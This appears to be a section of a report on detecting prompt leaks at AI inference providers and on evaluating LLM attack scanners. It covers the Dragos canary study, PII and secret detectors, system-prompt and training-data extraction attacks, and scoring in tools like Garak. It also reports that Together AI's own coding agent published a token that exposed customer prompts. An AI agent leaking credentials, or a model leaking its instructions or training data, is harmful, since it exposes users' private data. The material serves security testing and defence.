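Dragos also concluded that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests, because the providers processed those requests alongside the bait (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Dragos had to infer this, since it could watch only its own keys. The inference is sound for the late-October windows, because an attacker who took every one of Dragos's requests, including rejected ones, was probably not selecting which ones to copy.

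### Links that a security monitor opened

A fetched link is much weaker evidence than a used key, because many programs routinely open links. A model with a search tool may open a link to answer the question, and a chat program may open it to show a preview. A large American provider kept opening one of Dragos's links for more than two months after a single request to its search service. The first visit could have been part of the search, but the later ones show that the provider had kept the address.

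OpenRouter at first took the fetches from MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, as a sign that outsiders might be reading prompts. Test links had been opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests. OpenRouter warned users by email that third parties might have seen their prompts to MiniMax models and the responses, according to 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, and advised them to change their keys. Dragos's write-up does not name the Chinese lab, but Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that had exposed user data, according to a Reuters report relayed in The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026).

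MiniMax gave its own explanation in a November 24 notice, which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarizes. An automated security monitor had copied links from some requests that other companies forwarded to MiniMax, logged the links, and visited some of them. OpenRouter had identified some of these requests as ZDR. MiniMax said it had recorded only URLs and IP addresses and had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that anyone outside had received prompts or answers. It switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it had confirmed and deleted the recorded URLs.

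If this account is right, these fetches are a false positive for prompt theft by an outsider. They are also evidence that the provider kept part of a ZDR prompt, which MiniMax has confirmed. An assessor who dismisses the whole episode as a false alarm would miss a real breach of the ZDR promise.

A provider would have a weak case for arguing that a list of links is not a stored prompt, because a link is part of the prompt. It may be the most sensitive part, since many file-sharing links open for anyone who has the address. Opening a link can also have effects of its own, such as using up one that works only once. The provider might also argue that its terms allow security checks on ZDR traffic, which could succeed if the customer had agreed to such terms.

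It is less clear which company broke the promise, because many of these requests reached MiniMax through other companies. A company that accepts a ZDR request and forwards it to a system that keeps logs has arguably broken the promise itself, even if MiniMax never agreed to it.

MiniMax's explanation doesn't account for everything that Dragos saw. A program on another company's cloud also tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in prompts, but only when the prompts were sent to MiniMax's models. A link checker could conceivably do this by accident, but trying to copy a private repository is further from routine monitoring than opening a web page.

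In another case, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded from this that whoever posted the full link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt. That may be right, but an employee looking into Dragos's report could also have searched a log containing just the links for those eight characters and shared the match with colleagues. The episode proves that someone kept the link for more than three weeks, but not that they kept the rest of the prompt.

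Outsiders can't settle this from the canaries alone. MiniMax's assurance covers only the requests it checked. Deleting the URLs protected users but also removed records that an independent investigator might have wanted. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, cautiously told customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed and to replace it. This advice is sensible even if MiniMax's account is completely accurate, because keys are easy to replace.

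### How OpenRouter and the providers responded

On November 22, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero data retention (ZDR) status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. OpenRouter said it had notified all customers who might be affected and that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

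Neither number is a count of breaches. Some of the 125 endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, while OpenRouter removed others as a precaution. OpenRouter has not named the three providers it dropped, and Dragos has not named the three that attackers broke into, so they may not be the same companies. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) repeats a claim from social media that the dropped providers were AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala, but OpenRouter has not confirmed this.

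OpenRouter's announcement links to notices from three providers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, compares their explanations.

| Provider | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published a token that opened a private store of prompt samples, and someone downloaded them | Requests to MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, mainly from June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14 |
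| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without full security hardening and could read requests during processing | Requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 |
| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own service, where third parties may have read or stored them | Some requests to MiniMax models, with no dates given |

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) confirms that the company's security incident involved a subset of the prompts sent to its shared inference service in June and July. The company had collected these prompts for software testing. Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026) reports that the downloaded material included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

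Those five decoys are good support for the canary method, because the provider's own investigation matched what they had indicated. A used key can point to a provider, but it couldn't have shown that the cause was a token in a public code repository, which Together AI had to find in its own records. In the late-October theft, the attacker seems to have copied requests as they arrived. In the Together AI case, the attacker took stored samples, so not collecting them, or deleting them sooner, would have prevented the loss.

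Miller notes that Phala offers only private inference, in which special hardware is meant to keep even the provider from reading a prompt. This protection depends on every server running the right software, and the server in this case was missing part of that software.

OpenRouter now plans to run its own canary tests continuously and to check network routes for undisclosed forwarding. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status will have to pass validation to regain it. This would be an improvement, since ZDR status has until now relied largely on providers' own assurances.

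Customers can reduce the risk through settings, although the defaults are loose. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, a developer can set an option that sends a request only to zero-data-retention (ZDR) endpoints. A separate option for data collection is set to "allow" by default, but the developer can change it to "deny". Turning off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them. Even the right settings bind only the company that receives the request, so Dragos recommends choosing the provider by name and testing whether the privacy settings change the route.

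### When no canary goes off

A canary that triggers no alarm is much weaker evidence than one that does. Every alarm in the Dragos study required somebody to use the bait. A provider that promised ZDR but stored every prompt for a year would trigger no alarm if nobody opened the links or tried the keys. Canaries can therefore reveal a broken ZDR promise, but they can't confirm that a provider has kept one, which would require inspecting its storage and deletion records.

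Thieves may also leave planted AWS keys unused. Someone looking for medical histories or merger plans might have no interest in cloud accounts, and a careful attacker may suspect a trap or keep the keys for later. A provider could also mask anything that looks like a password before saving a prompt, which would remove the keys from the stored copy but leave the customer's medical question in it.

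Canary tests can also miss a leak because of timing. Together AI's leaked samples came mainly from four days in June and July, so a tester who sent canaries only in August would have seen nothing and might have declared the service clean. A tester who stopped watching after three weeks would have missed the link that surfaced on Feishu on day 24.

Small tests can also miss a leak by chance. If an attacker copies one request in a thousand at random and tries every key, a test with 500 canaries has a 39% chance of detecting the leak, and one with 3,000 has a 95% chance. Dragos's two million prompts gave it far more statistical power than most companies could afford, but it spread them over many services and four months, so it tested any one provider much less on any one day.

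Companies can partly make up for this by planting a few canaries in their ordinary traffic and leaving them there, as Dragos advises. A tester who reports that no canary was triggered should state how many there were, which dates and routes they covered, and how long they were monitored.

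## Searching prompts and answers for sensitive data

A tester who plants a canary knows exactly which string to look for. Most sensitive data contains no planted string, so testers and companies rely on detectors, programs that flag anything in prompts and answers that resembles a secret or a personal detail. Most false positives occur because the text alone rarely shows whether a match, such as a card number, is real, where it came from or who may read it.

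### One answer, several detectors

Suppose a shop's support assistant gives this answer:

> Jordan Paris paid for order 4012 8888 8888 1881 with card 4111 1111 1111 1111. Our refund tool, Stella, signs in with the key Rm4tX9bQe7LsW2hZ and is running build a3f9c07e5b12d846.

The customer's name, the card number and the key are sensitive. The order number, the tool's name and the build number are harmless. (The card number is a standard test number, but assume here that it is real.)

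The simplest detectors use patterns, usually written as regular expressions, that describe the shape of a piece of text. For example, a pattern might match four groups of four digits. Patterns also work well for keys whose issuer gives them a fixed prefix and length, but the key in this answer has neither.

A check digit narrows the matches. Card issuers choose the last digit so that the whole number passes a test called the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. The card number totals 30 and the order number totals 90, so both pass. One in ten random numbers passes, so the check removes about 90% of accidental matches.

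Randomness scores look for keys that follow no known format. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) describes such generic secrets as random, high-entropy strings. Entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c),

where p(c) is the share of the string made up of character c. The string "passwordpassword" scores 2.75 bits per character. The key scores 4.0, but so does the build number, and so would the letters A to P in alphabetical order, because the formula ignores the order of the characters.

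Name-recognition models learn from text in which people have marked the names, and they use the surrounding words as clues. LLM detectors work from a written description of what counts as sensitive. They can take the words "order" and "build" into account, but they cost more to run, and if an outside provider hosts one, that provider receives another copy of the text.

| Method | Sensitive items it should catch | Harmless items it may flag |
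|---|---|---|
| Pattern for 16 digits | Card number | Order number |
| Pattern and check digit | Card number | Order number |
| Randomness score | Key | Build number |
| Name-recognition model | Customer's name, unless it takes "Jordan" and "Paris" for places | Stella |
| LLM detector | Probably all three | Probably none |

Many products combine these methods. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) used patterns to find candidate secrets and a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to judge them. The combination reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.985. *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* (Davis, 2026), a paper from the security training organization SANS, examines whether large and small language models can classify sensitive data that employees upload to chatbots. Davis argues that recognizing sensitive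 data takes context, but that commercial products still depend mostly on patterns and keywords.

### Checking what a detector flags

Placeholder and expired keys cause many false alarms, because tutorials and sample code are full of strings that only look like secrets. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) searched real conversations about code for keys, first with patterns and then with a model trained to remove placeholders. People then read the remaining 209 conversations and found actual secrets in 111. A second language model can do some of this reviewing. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials exposed in live web applications, one model extracted 247 candidate secrets and another, GPT-5.5, agreed on 207. But even when two models agree that a string looks like a secret, it may no longer work.

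The issuer of a key knows whether it still works, and some companies' scanners query the issuer automatically. Checking a key can do harm, though. Signing in with a stranger's key may be illegal even if the tester only wants to see whether it works, and pasting the key into a checking website creates another copy. If the key belongs to the tester's own company, the key's owner can look it up in the issuer's control panel, but should replace it first if there is any doubt. An expired key is useless to a thief but may still prove that the application leaked something.

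*Public contact details* look like personal data, but anyone may have them. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector that flags a company's phone number, while OpenAI's Privacy Filter is meant to flag only numbers that belong to private people. A tester can check whether the company publishes its number. But typing a private person's address into a search engine to see whether it is public would disclose it to the search company.

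An assistant's answer often repeats the user's own data, for example when a customer types a card number and the assistant confirms it. A detector can recognize these cases by comparing the answer with the user's message and with the records that user is allowed to see. A detector that scans only answers will report the customer's own card number as a leak.

Ordinary text contains many numbers that look like payment card or phone numbers. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) includes a test pair in which the digits 668775937744 appear once as part of a payment card number and once as the number of pen strokes in an artwork. The nearby words show which is which, but many pattern detectors ignore them. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) ran two sets of patterns over the Pile, a large collection of training text, and checked samples by hand. For phone numbers, the older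 set had a precision of nearly zero and the improved one averaged 0.3. The improved set flagged about 1.28 million strings as phone numbers, of which the researchers estimated that 278,000 were real.

Checking for *invented data* requires looking up the value in its source, such as the payroll record for a salary. If the tester gets access to the whole payroll, the lookup can expose more than the original answer did. It is safer to send the suspect value to the person who keeps the record and ask only whether it matches.

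### Invented keys

A model can learn what a company's keys look like without memorizing any of them. The prefix, length and permitted characters are the same in every key, so they appear many times in the training data, while the random part differs from key to key. When a prompt calls for a key, the model may therefore produce one with the correct format but a made-up random part.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, measured how often models invent plausible keys. They trained three language models on code examples containing real keys from five companies, 100 from each, and then tried to recover the keys. Of the results that passed the format checks, between about 2% (OpenAI) and 24% (Google) were real keys. The rest were invented, even though the researchers had deliberately trained the models on real ones. A tester who counted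 every well-formed key as a leak would have overstated the number of leaks by a factor of four for Google and about forty for OpenAI.

Stricter tests of the string itself helped only a little. In one experiment, the researchers rejected candidates that contained repetitive stretches or repeated the same four characters too often. This kept all 170 real keys they had recovered, but raised the share of real keys among the candidates only from 6.2% to 6.9%, because the remaining fakes looked random enough to pass.

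The researchers could check each result against the list of keys in their own training examples. They had no such list for three deployed models, so they searched GitHub, a public code site, and found a match for each key they reported. They did not test the keys, for ethical reasons. A public match practically rules out the possibility that the model made up the key, but it doesn't show that the key works or ever did, because a sample key from a popular tutorial would also match.

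### Invented system prompts

A model asked for its hidden instructions can also make them up, and a fake system prompt is harder to spot than a fake key. Most real system prompts contain similar advice about being helpful and avoiding harm, so a model can write a convincing one from general knowledge.

Testers without access to the true text usually look for consistency. *AISPA* (2026), a study of system prompts collected in public repositories, reports that the collectors repeat each extraction in separate chats and keep the prompts that match. The study also compared six repositories and treated overlap between them as a sign of authenticity, although 38 prompts appeared in only one. Repetition helps detect text that a model invented at random, but it is much less useful when the model tends to give the same wrong answer each time.

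*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence of such habits. The researchers asked 41 commercial models about their instructions in many ways and counted an extraction as successful if a model's answers were similar enough to each other. All 41 models met this standard, but only one, Grok, supplied actual prompt text. The researchers classed 29% of the results as detailed descriptions and 68% as weak ones, containing little beyond a basic identity and generic guidelines. Eleven models named the wrong developer, and six of those never named the right one however the researchers asked.

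The "100% success" in the study is therefore a poor estimate of how many models leaked their instructions. The researchers acknowledge that their score measures agreement between attempts, not accuracy. They also queried the models through OpenRouter's API, which does not require a system prompt, so some models may have had no instructions to leak.

Comparing extracted prompts with known instructions gives firmer results. The prompt extracted from Grok had a similarity of 0.89 with the one its developer, xAI, had published, and one extracted from a component of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 0.94 against text recovered from the software. Two open-source coding tools, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, scored 0.87 and 0.67 respectively. Where the true text was available, consistency and accuracy were closely correlated, so consistency is a reasonable clue, but it can't show how a model behaves when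 it has no hidden instructions.

A company testing its own application has the true instructions, so it should compare the application's answers with them. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three ways to do this: an exact match, a score for words shared in the same order, and a score for similar meaning. Similarity scores need a control because unrelated assistants may share instructions, such as to be polite and refuse illegal requests. The tester can ask the same model the same questions with the instructions removed and compare the scores.

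Distinctive details are even better evidence. Suppose the HR chatbot's instructions tell it to send pension questions to extension 4417. If the chatbot says only that it must keep salaries confidential, it could be guessing. If it gives the extension, and never does so when the tester removes the instructions, the text has leaked. Planting a random code in the instructions would make the result even clearer. The tester then has to decide whether the leak matters. Recovering Grok's prompt, for example, reveals no secret, because xAI has published it.

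### How accurate the detectors are

Panebianco and colleagues built a test closer to a real leak than most, with 1,048 conversations between users and an assistant that searched invented emails, invoices, prescriptions and other documents. A person labeled each conversation by whether the answer revealed unauthorized information. LeakSealer, the researchers' own detector, groups similar conversations and trains a classifier on a person's judgments of typical examples from each group. The researchers tested it on a fifth of the conversations, alongside the safety model Llama Guard 3 and four general models used as judges.

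| Detector | Precision | Recall | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakSealer | 0.88 | 0.95 | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.59 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.45 | 14% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 31% |

The last column is calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which together imply that about half of the test conversations contained a leak. Leaks are far rarer in real traffic. If one answer in 1,000 leaked, LeakSealer at the same error rates would raise more than 100 false alarms for every correct one. Its lead over the other models may also be smaller on other data, because it had learned from conversations in the same collection as the test, while the other models had only instructions, plus a few examples for the judges.

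A single detector's scores can vary widely from test to test. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.96 on PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic set of personal data in several languages. On CredData, which contains credentials in software code, recall was 0.965 but precision was only 0.75, so a quarter of the text the filter flagged was not a labeled secret. The model card lists hashes, placeholders and sample credentials among the harmless strings the filter may remove. On SPY, a set of invented medical and legal questions, F1 was 0.545. A separate evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), reports F1 scores of 0.46 on SPY, 0.60 on customer-support text and 0.86 on another synthetic collection.

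Part of the drop on SPY occurs because SPY and the filter define personal data differently. SPY treats details as personal only if they belong to the person asking the question, so correctly detecting a relative's name counts as a false positive. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of SPY's training examples, F1 rose to 0.962. A company with its own rules about what is sensitive could probably improve a detector the same way.

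Hsu and Berlin showed how much labels can change a score. They had GPT-5 Mini relabel two public test sets under stricter written definitions. The new labels no longer count "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as containing a passport number, because nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. Their detector's recall for social security numbers was 0.237 under the old labels and 0.923 under the new ones, for the same outputs. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the removed labels and agreed with the removal about 70% of the time, so the new labels are an improvement overall but far from certain. The new labels also give an advantage to the researchers' own detector, which was trained on labels made in the same way, although it still had the best recall in 9 of 14 comparisons under the original labels.

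### Filters in live use

A detector can run while people use the application, and it can block, mask or just record what it finds. Datadog's *Sensitive Data Scanner* searches both prompts and answers for sensitive information and redacts it. When a detector blocks or masks text, a false positive can remove the order number a customer asked for or stop an employee from sending a harmless document.

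Different settings need different thresholds. In its Russian-language test set for live filters, *GLiNER Guard* (2026) treats a missed item as the more serious error in settings such as banking, where personal data is expected, but puts more weight on avoiding false alarms in general conversation, where such data is rare. Cloudflare's *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis* describes a confidence threshold based on the words around a match. The company introduced it because US social security numbers are easy to confuse with taxpayer, bank account and phone numbers.

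Hsu and Berlin set each detector's thresholds so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for each type of data. At those thresholds, their detector found 97.6% of the card numbers in one test set under the new labels, while detectors from NVIDIA and Fastino found 68.5% and 56.8%. The limit is stricter than most, but it applies to each type separately, so a filter that looks for all 12 types could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

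Mislabeling sensitive data can be a problem even when a detector is right to flag it. NVIDIA's detector labeled one German card number as a tax number, and Fastino's labeled it as a phone number. A company that blocks card numbers but only records phone numbers would have let it through if it relied on Fastino's label.

Specialized text can produce many more false positives than ordinary chat. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) ran Presidio, a widely used open-source detector, on tutoring transcripts. Precision was 0.254 and recall 0.747, so about three of every four flagged items were not personal data, and many were numbers from the math. Language models given instructions suited to the material cut false positives by as much as 90% with similar recall. The study removed personal data from stored transcripts, but a live filter with Presidio's settings would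 remove the same numbers from a lesson.

Dates also cause false positives. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured a precision of 0.619 for OpenAI's filter on 100 synthetic examples, and dates made up 44.5% of the false positives. The sample is small, but masking ordinary dates would make a scheduling assistant nearly useless.

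Searching in two stages takes less compute than running a large model on everything. A small detector scans all the traffic, and a slower model or a person reviews only what the detector flags. This reduces false positives, but the second stage can't recover anything the first one missed.

### What detectors miss

Detectors depend heavily on clues in the text. OpenAI's filter found 86% of the personal data when de Bourcy and colleagues put a phrase such as "my home landline number" before each item, and 58% when they gave no clue. For phone numbers alone, the share it found fell from 92% to 32%. The filter also becomes less likely to flag an item as the distance from its clue grows, for example when a user says early on that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number later.

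Detectors can also miss partial data, such as initials or the last four digits of an identity number. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 23% of complete items but 2% of partial ones. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 78% and 84% of the partial items. The test also counts masks such as "[NAME]" as items to find, which makes sense for checking a redacted document. But in a leak test, a mask may mean that the protection worked, so flagging it would be a false positive.

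Translation can hide data from a detector trained mostly on other languages. On items marked as sensitive in both sets of labels, Hsu and Berlin's detector found at least 97% in six European languages but only about 65% to 77% in Hindi and Telugu. Changing the format has a similar effect. OpenAI's filter found 67% of items when their digits were spelled out as words and 63% when unusual spaces broke them up. Encoding, which rewrites text in another set of symbols, can completely hide the pattern from a detector that doesn't decode the text first.

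Paraphrased leaks are the hardest to detect because they may contain no identifier. If the HR chatbot says that "the newest manager in the Lisbon office is off for heart surgery", colleagues will know who that is, although the sentence contains no name or number. An LLM detector might recognize the health detail, but it would need the staff list to determine that only one person fits. A tester who can read the retrieved documents is more likely to catch the leak, by comparing the facts in the answer with those in the restricted files.

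## Attack scanners and how they score an answer

Detectors that search ordinary traffic can only find leaks that have already happened. An attack scanner tries to cause leaks by sending a system hundreds or thousands of hostile prompts. It reports an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that its evaluator counts as successful. The evaluator usually has only text to judge from, so it makes many of the same mistakes as a leak detector, and those mistakes affect the ASR.

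### From prompt to score

Garak is an open-source scanner that Nvidia maintains. It tests for many kinds of failure, including leaks of training data. Garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* describes the parts of a scan, which run in this order:

1. A probe supplies prompts meant to cause one type of failure.
2. Garak sends each prompt to the target, which can be a bare model or a complete chatbot.
3. It stores the prompt and the answer together.
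4. An evaluator examines each stored answer and marks it as a hit, meaning that the attack succeeded, or a pass.
5. Garak adds up the hits and passes for each pair of probe and evaluator.

(Garak's documentation calls the part in step 4 a "detector" and uses "evaluator" for the part that adds up the results.) Because the answers are saved, a tester can rescore an old scan with a different evaluator without repeating the attacks. According to Garak's *Reporting*, the program also logs hits separately. Someone who reviews only that log can find false positives but not attacks that the evaluator missed.

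Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write the success rate as

ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ)),

where N is the number of attempts, xᵢ is a prompt, M(xᵢ) is the target's answer, and the evaluator E returns 1 for a hit and 0 for a pass. The rate is a function of E as well as of the target, so two evaluators can give different rates for the same answers.

Two scoring rules sometimes give opposite results for the same answers. One of Garak's probes asks a model to repeat a word such as "poem" many times, to try to make it recite training data. Under the first rule, an answer is a hit if it adds other content to the repetition. Under the second, it is a hit if it contains no refusal. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the results for 36 answers from the Chinese model Kimi K2. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0% under the first rule and 100% under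 the second. For Google's Gemma 3n, AVID lists one hit in 36 under the first rule and 36 under the second. Most likely the models repeated the word as asked, which is neither a leak nor a refusal.

Garak's summary grade for a group of tests is the lowest score in the group, so that a serious failure isn't hidden. One unsuitable rule can therefore lower the whole grade. As Garak's *Calibration* explains, the program also compares each pass rate with those of other recent models. This partly cancels errors that affect all models alike, but a model that refuses in unusual words could still look worse than average without being any easier to attack.

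### Rules and judges

Evaluators come in two main types. Rule-based evaluators look for fixed words or patterns, so they take little computing power and give consistent results. They made up 82% of the built-in evaluators in the version of Garak that Erez and colleagues tested. LLM judges are language models that read the prompt, the answer, and instructions on what counts as success, then return a verdict.

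The "no refusal" rule is a typical keyword rule. Garak's list of phrases comes from ChatGPT refusals, and the scanner counts a hit whenever an answer contains none of these phrases. The rule therefore works best on models that refuse in the same words as ChatGPT.

Suppose a tester asks the HR chatbot four times for a colleague's salary, which the tester has no right to see, and gets four different answers. A simple keyword rule counts an answer as a hit unless it contains "I'm sorry" or "I can't". The table compares the rule's verdicts with those of a competent LLM judge.

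| Answer | Keyword rule | LLM judge | Real leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, I can't share that." | Pass | Pass | No |
| "Please ask the payroll office about salaries." | Hit | Pass | No |
| "She earns €58,300." (an invented figure) | Hit | Hit | No |
| "I can't give exact salaries, but she earns just over €61,000." (correct) | Pass | Hit | Yes |

The second answer is a polite refusal, but the rule counts it as a successful attack. Release notes from the security vendor F5, *April 16, 2026* (2026), describe a new refusal evaluator that also detects implicit refusals such as "I don't have access to that information", so that customers have fewer supposed vulnerabilities to check by hand.

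Both evaluators in the table give an ASR of 50%, although their verdicts differ on two of the four answers and the true rate is 25%. Similar scores from two evaluators are therefore weak evidence that either score is right. The judge handles wording better, but it can't detect that the third figure is invented because it has no access to the payroll record.

### Four scanners in 2024

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu made the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024). They ran Garak, Giskard, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval against four models, using about 5,000 prompts. They then labeled over 1,000 answers by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts. In the worst case, an evaluator in Garak misclassified 37% of attacks. The scanners that relied on LLM judges, PyRIT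 and Giskard, were the most reliable.

Their examples include errors in both directions. One rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed an answer in which the model said it was willing to produce unethical content. Another rule required a colon after a certain name and missed a successful attack because the model left the colon out. An LLM judge recognized that half of an answer contained harmful advice but passed it because the other half was a refusal.

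The clearest false positive came from Giskard, which uses one model to write safety requirements for the target and another to check them. A tester's prompt asked how to hack a school's computers, and the target refused. Giskard still reported a vulnerability because the first model had made up a requirement that the target offer users a way to report problems, and the refusal didn't include one.

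The comparison used versions from the second half of 2024, and all four tools have changed since. It showed that errors were common in both rules and judges, but it compared whole scanners, which differ in their prompts as well as their evaluators.

### Changing only the evaluator

In March 2026, Erez and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, isolated the evaluator's effect. They ran 25 categories of Garak's attacks against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, and collected about 23,000 answers. Garak's built-in evaluators scored the answers first, and then Grok 4.1 scored them again as an LLM judge, using general instructions for recognizing a successful attack.

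The two disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of answers in six of them. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% in the "continuation" category to 97% in the "misleading" category.

To determine which evaluator was wrong when they disagreed, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the answers in the 22 unstable categories. They counted an evaluator as correct when it matched those labels. They also tried two more judges, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4, and a majority vote of all three. The table gives accuracy in percent for selected categories.

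| Category | Garak's own evaluators | GPT-4o | Phi-4 | Grok 4.1 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak replay | 88.0 | 60.7 | 57.0 | 79.0 | 64.0 |
| Divergence | 37.0 | 98.1 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Misleading | 2.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 93.7 | 97.0 |
| Malware generation | 20.7 | 96.0 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| Topic | 51.2 | 62.5 | 58.9 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
| All 22 categories | 72.4 | 85.3 | 82.0 | 89.3 | 88.1 |

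Every judge beat the built-in evaluators overall. The vote did slightly worse than Grok alone, because two weaker judges can outvote a better one. Accuracy on "misleading" was only 2.0%, so reversing the verdicts would make them 98% accurate. Such consistent errors suggest that the scanner and the reference model used opposite definitions of success. No evaluator did well on "topic", which tests whether a model will engage with controversial subjects. Erez and colleagues suggest that such a test may lack a clear criterion for success and need revision or removal.

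The study's best-known figure is that scores can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This figure comes from comparing Grok with GPT-5.2, not with Garak's rules. If the two models disagree on 33% of the answers in a category, the researchers draw a range of 33 points on each side of Grok's ASR. This worst case assumes that all the disagreements go the same way. If 17 of 100 answers had disagreements in one direction and 16 in the other, the two rates would differ by only one point. Differences can also exceed 33 points. Grok's 59.5% accuracy on "topic" gives a range of about 40 points in either direction by the same formula, and the two fixed rules in the Kimi K2 example were 100 points apart.

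### Leak replay and divergence

In the two categories about training data, the fixed rules beat every judge on leak replay but did much worse than all of them on divergence.

Leak replay tests whether a model can reproduce passages from novels and newspaper articles. As Garak describes it, some prompts hide a name in a passage and ask for it, while others give the beginning of a passage and ask for the rest. Garak already has the correct text, so it checks whether the answer contains the hidden name or, for a continuation, starts with the correct text.

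The reference model didn't have the missing text. Its published instructions supply only the attack's goal, the prompt and the answer, and the judges apparently had the same information. One sample passage, reproduced in *LiteratureCloze*, describes someone "dressed and hatted" coming in with a cup of tea. The right name is Gerty. If a target answers "Clara", a judge that doesn't remember the book can't tell that this is wrong, and the answer looks just as cooperative as the correct one. The fixed rule detects the error because it only has to compare the answer with the right name.

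The rule can still make mistakes when a model writes "Here is the rest of the passage" before reciting it perfectly, because the answer fails the check on the opening words. A judge that also received the correct text could recognize this case, so the low scores are due more to missing information than to a general weakness of LLM judges.

Divergence tests what a model does when told to repeat a word. It copies an attack on ChatGPT that Milad Nasr and colleagues described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). After repeating "poem" several hundred times, ChatGPT began producing other text, which was often nonsense but in a small fraction of cases was copied from its training data.

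Garak sends similar prompts but, unlike Nasr and colleagues, does not compare the output with known text. According to Garak's description of the rule, any answer other than a refusal is a hit if it stops repeating the word and adds other content. If a model writes "poem" 200 times and then adds "Let me know if you'd like more", the rule can report a possible leak of training data. The second rule, which looks for refusals, also flags a model that keeps repeating the word. Most of the built-in evaluators' errors in this category are therefore probably false positives. A judge can recognize that a closing remark is not training data without comparing it with known text.

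The order reverses because the leak replay rule compares the answer with the text the scanner is looking for, while the divergence rule only detects unusual behavior that sometimes comes before a leak.

### What the reference labels can settle

All these accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2's labels. To check them, one author labeled 200 randomly chosen answers across the 25 categories and agreed with the model on 93%. GPT-5.2 wrongly reported a successful attack in ten of the 14 disagreements and missed one in the other four. Seven of the ten false positives came from two categories that test encoded text and terminal control codes, where the model tended to accept a partly decoded answer as a full success.

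This check reasonably supports the overall result. If GPT-5.2 is wrong on 7% of all answers, each evaluator's true accuracy can differ from its measured accuracy by at most seven points. In the worst case, Grok would fall to about 82% and the built-in rules would rise to about 79%, so Grok would still be narrowly ahead. Using several annotators who had no part in the study would make the check stronger.

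Two hundred answers spread over 25 categories average eight per category, which is little evidence about any single one. Even a category with no errors in eight answers could have a true error rate of about 30%.

For leak replay, GPT-5.2's labels may be less reliable than the rule they are meant to test. The study used up to 100 prompts per category on each of three models, so the rule's 88.0% accuracy means it disagreed with the labels on about 36 of 300 answers. The rule had the correct text, while GPT-5.2 had to rely on its memory of the book, so the rule was probably right in many of those cases. That would put its real accuracy above 88%. We can't tell how much the judges' scores would change, because the judges may make some of the same mistakes as GPT-5.2.

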